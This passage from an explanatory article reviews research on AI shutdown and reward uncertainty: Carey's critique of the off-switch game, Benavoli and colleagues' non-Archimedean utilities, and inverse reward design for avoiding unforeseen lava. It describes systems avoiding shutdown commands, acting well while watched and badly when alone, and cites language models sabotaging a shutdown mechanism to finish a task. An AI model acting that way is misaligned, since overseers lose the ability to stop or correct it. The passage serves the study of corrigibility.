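| Also gets a large reward for shutting down | Even a working system shuts itself down |
| Also gets as much for shutting down as it expected from carrying on | The faulty system can be stopped only if avoiding the command has a small price |

The last design fails if the system can gain even slightly by avoiding the command, for example by reusing parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else.

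Carey's worked examples all use a sign error, but he notes that, with trivial changes, a wrong prior could cause the same problem. In the hotel example, suppose Rob's prior wrongly excludes the possibility that Alice will dislike the hotel, and puts the utility between 10 and 90. Booking is then worth 50 and asking is worth 50(1 − ε), so any chance of a wrong answer makes Rob book without asking. If Alice refuses, Rob concludes that she has made a mistake. Her answers can't correct the prior, because Rob has no model in which a refusal is right.

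One proposed safeguard is to let the system act alone only if it has predicted the person's instructions accurately for a while. Carey shows that this can fail too. If the system treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its predictions will look perfect as long as the person chooses the good one. It may then always choose the bad one when it acts alone. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove the module, a problem he leaves open.

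### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, agree that uncertainty is necessary for safety but argue that it isn't enough. In their version of the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's utilities from her choices between pairs of options. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices in each. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred to her. Robots that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty sometimes deferred to her, and calculating that uncertainty more accurately made little difference.

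A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or considers them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues think people's preferences are often incomplete. Alice may care about both price and comfort without a fixed rate of exchange between them. If forced to choose between a cheap hotel and a comfortable one, she may pick the cheap one today and the comfortable one tomorrow. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete would see this as error, and a robot that is certain of her wishes has no reason to defer to someone who makes errors. Developers often train language models on similar forced choices between two answers.

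Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options. They prove that no alternative is then strictly better for the robot than deferring to a rational person. However, the robot may also be unable to compare its own options, and in their model it then takes no action.

Their other proposal concerns shutdown. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning enough small benefits can outweigh any large one. Suppose obeying a shutdown command is worth 25 and completing each task is worth 10. A robot with two tasks left will obey, but one with three will ignore the command, because 30 is more than 25. The designer could raise the value of obeying, but a long enough list of tasks would still exceed it. Making that value infinite doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer tell a good task from a poor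 one.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option two scores, one for obeying the shutdown command and one for the task. The robot compares the task scores only if the options are equal on obedience, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if the first letters are the same. Utilities like these are non-Archimedean, because no number of completed tasks can make up for disobeying. The obedience score depends on the command, so the robot has no reason to shut down when nobody has asked it to.

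This solves the problem of adding up tasks, but it assumes that the command is clear and that the robot will certainly be able to obey it. If obedience were only probable, the robot would give up any amount of useful work to make it even slightly more likely. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with a strict rule against killing, which might forbid a robot to drive anywhere because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Their game also begins after the person has decided whether to give the command, so it doesn't cover a robot that can stop her from giving it, which is how some of Carey's designs failed.

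Benavoli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This is evidence that the shutdown problem is real, but the experiment didn't test whether giving an agent explicit uncertainty about people's wishes would solve it.

### Avoiding lava or asking about it

A shutdown command is useful only if somebody sees the danger in time. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) addresses a danger that the designer never thought of. In its experiments, a designer programs a robot to cross a grid to a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training grid contains only the target, grass and dirt, but the grid the researchers use to test the robot also contains lava.

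The robot treats the reward function she wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour in training. If she had liked grass, a function that keeps the robot off it would have served her badly, so her choice is evidence that she dislikes grass. But the training grid had no lava, so the robot's behaviour there would have been equally good whatever she thought of lava, and her choice is not evidence either way.

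This uncertainty doesn't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the robot's reward and each step subtracts 1. The robot can reach the target in three steps by crossing a square of lava, or in seven by going around it. It thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. It may also be able to ask the designer about lava, which subtracts 1 from its reward.

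| Plan | Lava is −20 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Go round | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask first | 2 | 6 | 26 | 11.3 | 2 |

A robot that can't ask a human will cross the lava if it maximises its average reward, but go around it if it plans for the worst case. The 2017 researchers therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning, and their robot avoided the lava even when the designer had given it no indicator for lava and it had to rely on raw observations. The experiments used small grids with four types of terrain, so they demonstrate the idea but don't establish that it would work in a complicated environment.

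*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes the other approach by having the agent question the designer, and it uses the same assumption to interpret her choice of reward function. In the table, asking has the best average and never leads the robot into harmful lava, although a strict worst-case rule would reject it, as it rejected the harmless test of the device. But a question helps only if it concerns the right hazard and the designer answers in time. The risk-averse robot needs only to recognise that the terrain is unfamiliar, but it will also keep avoiding unfamiliar terrain that is harmless or even useful.

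*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later combined the two methods, using both questions and risk-averse planning. Among the ways to plan that it lists, the robot can consider the worst reward for each state or for a whole path, or compare each state's reward with that of a familiar baseline.

Rewards have no natural zero, which matters for a cautious robot that picks the plan with the highest worst-case score. Suppose one possible reward function gives two plans scores of 5 and 3, and another gives them 1 and 4. The plans' worst scores are 1 and 3, so the robot picks the second plan. Adding 10 to both scores from the second function doesn't change which plan scores higher under that function, but the worst scores become 5 and 3, so the robot now picks the first plan. Measuring each score against a baseline removes this ambiguity, but the designer then has to decide what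 counts as normal.
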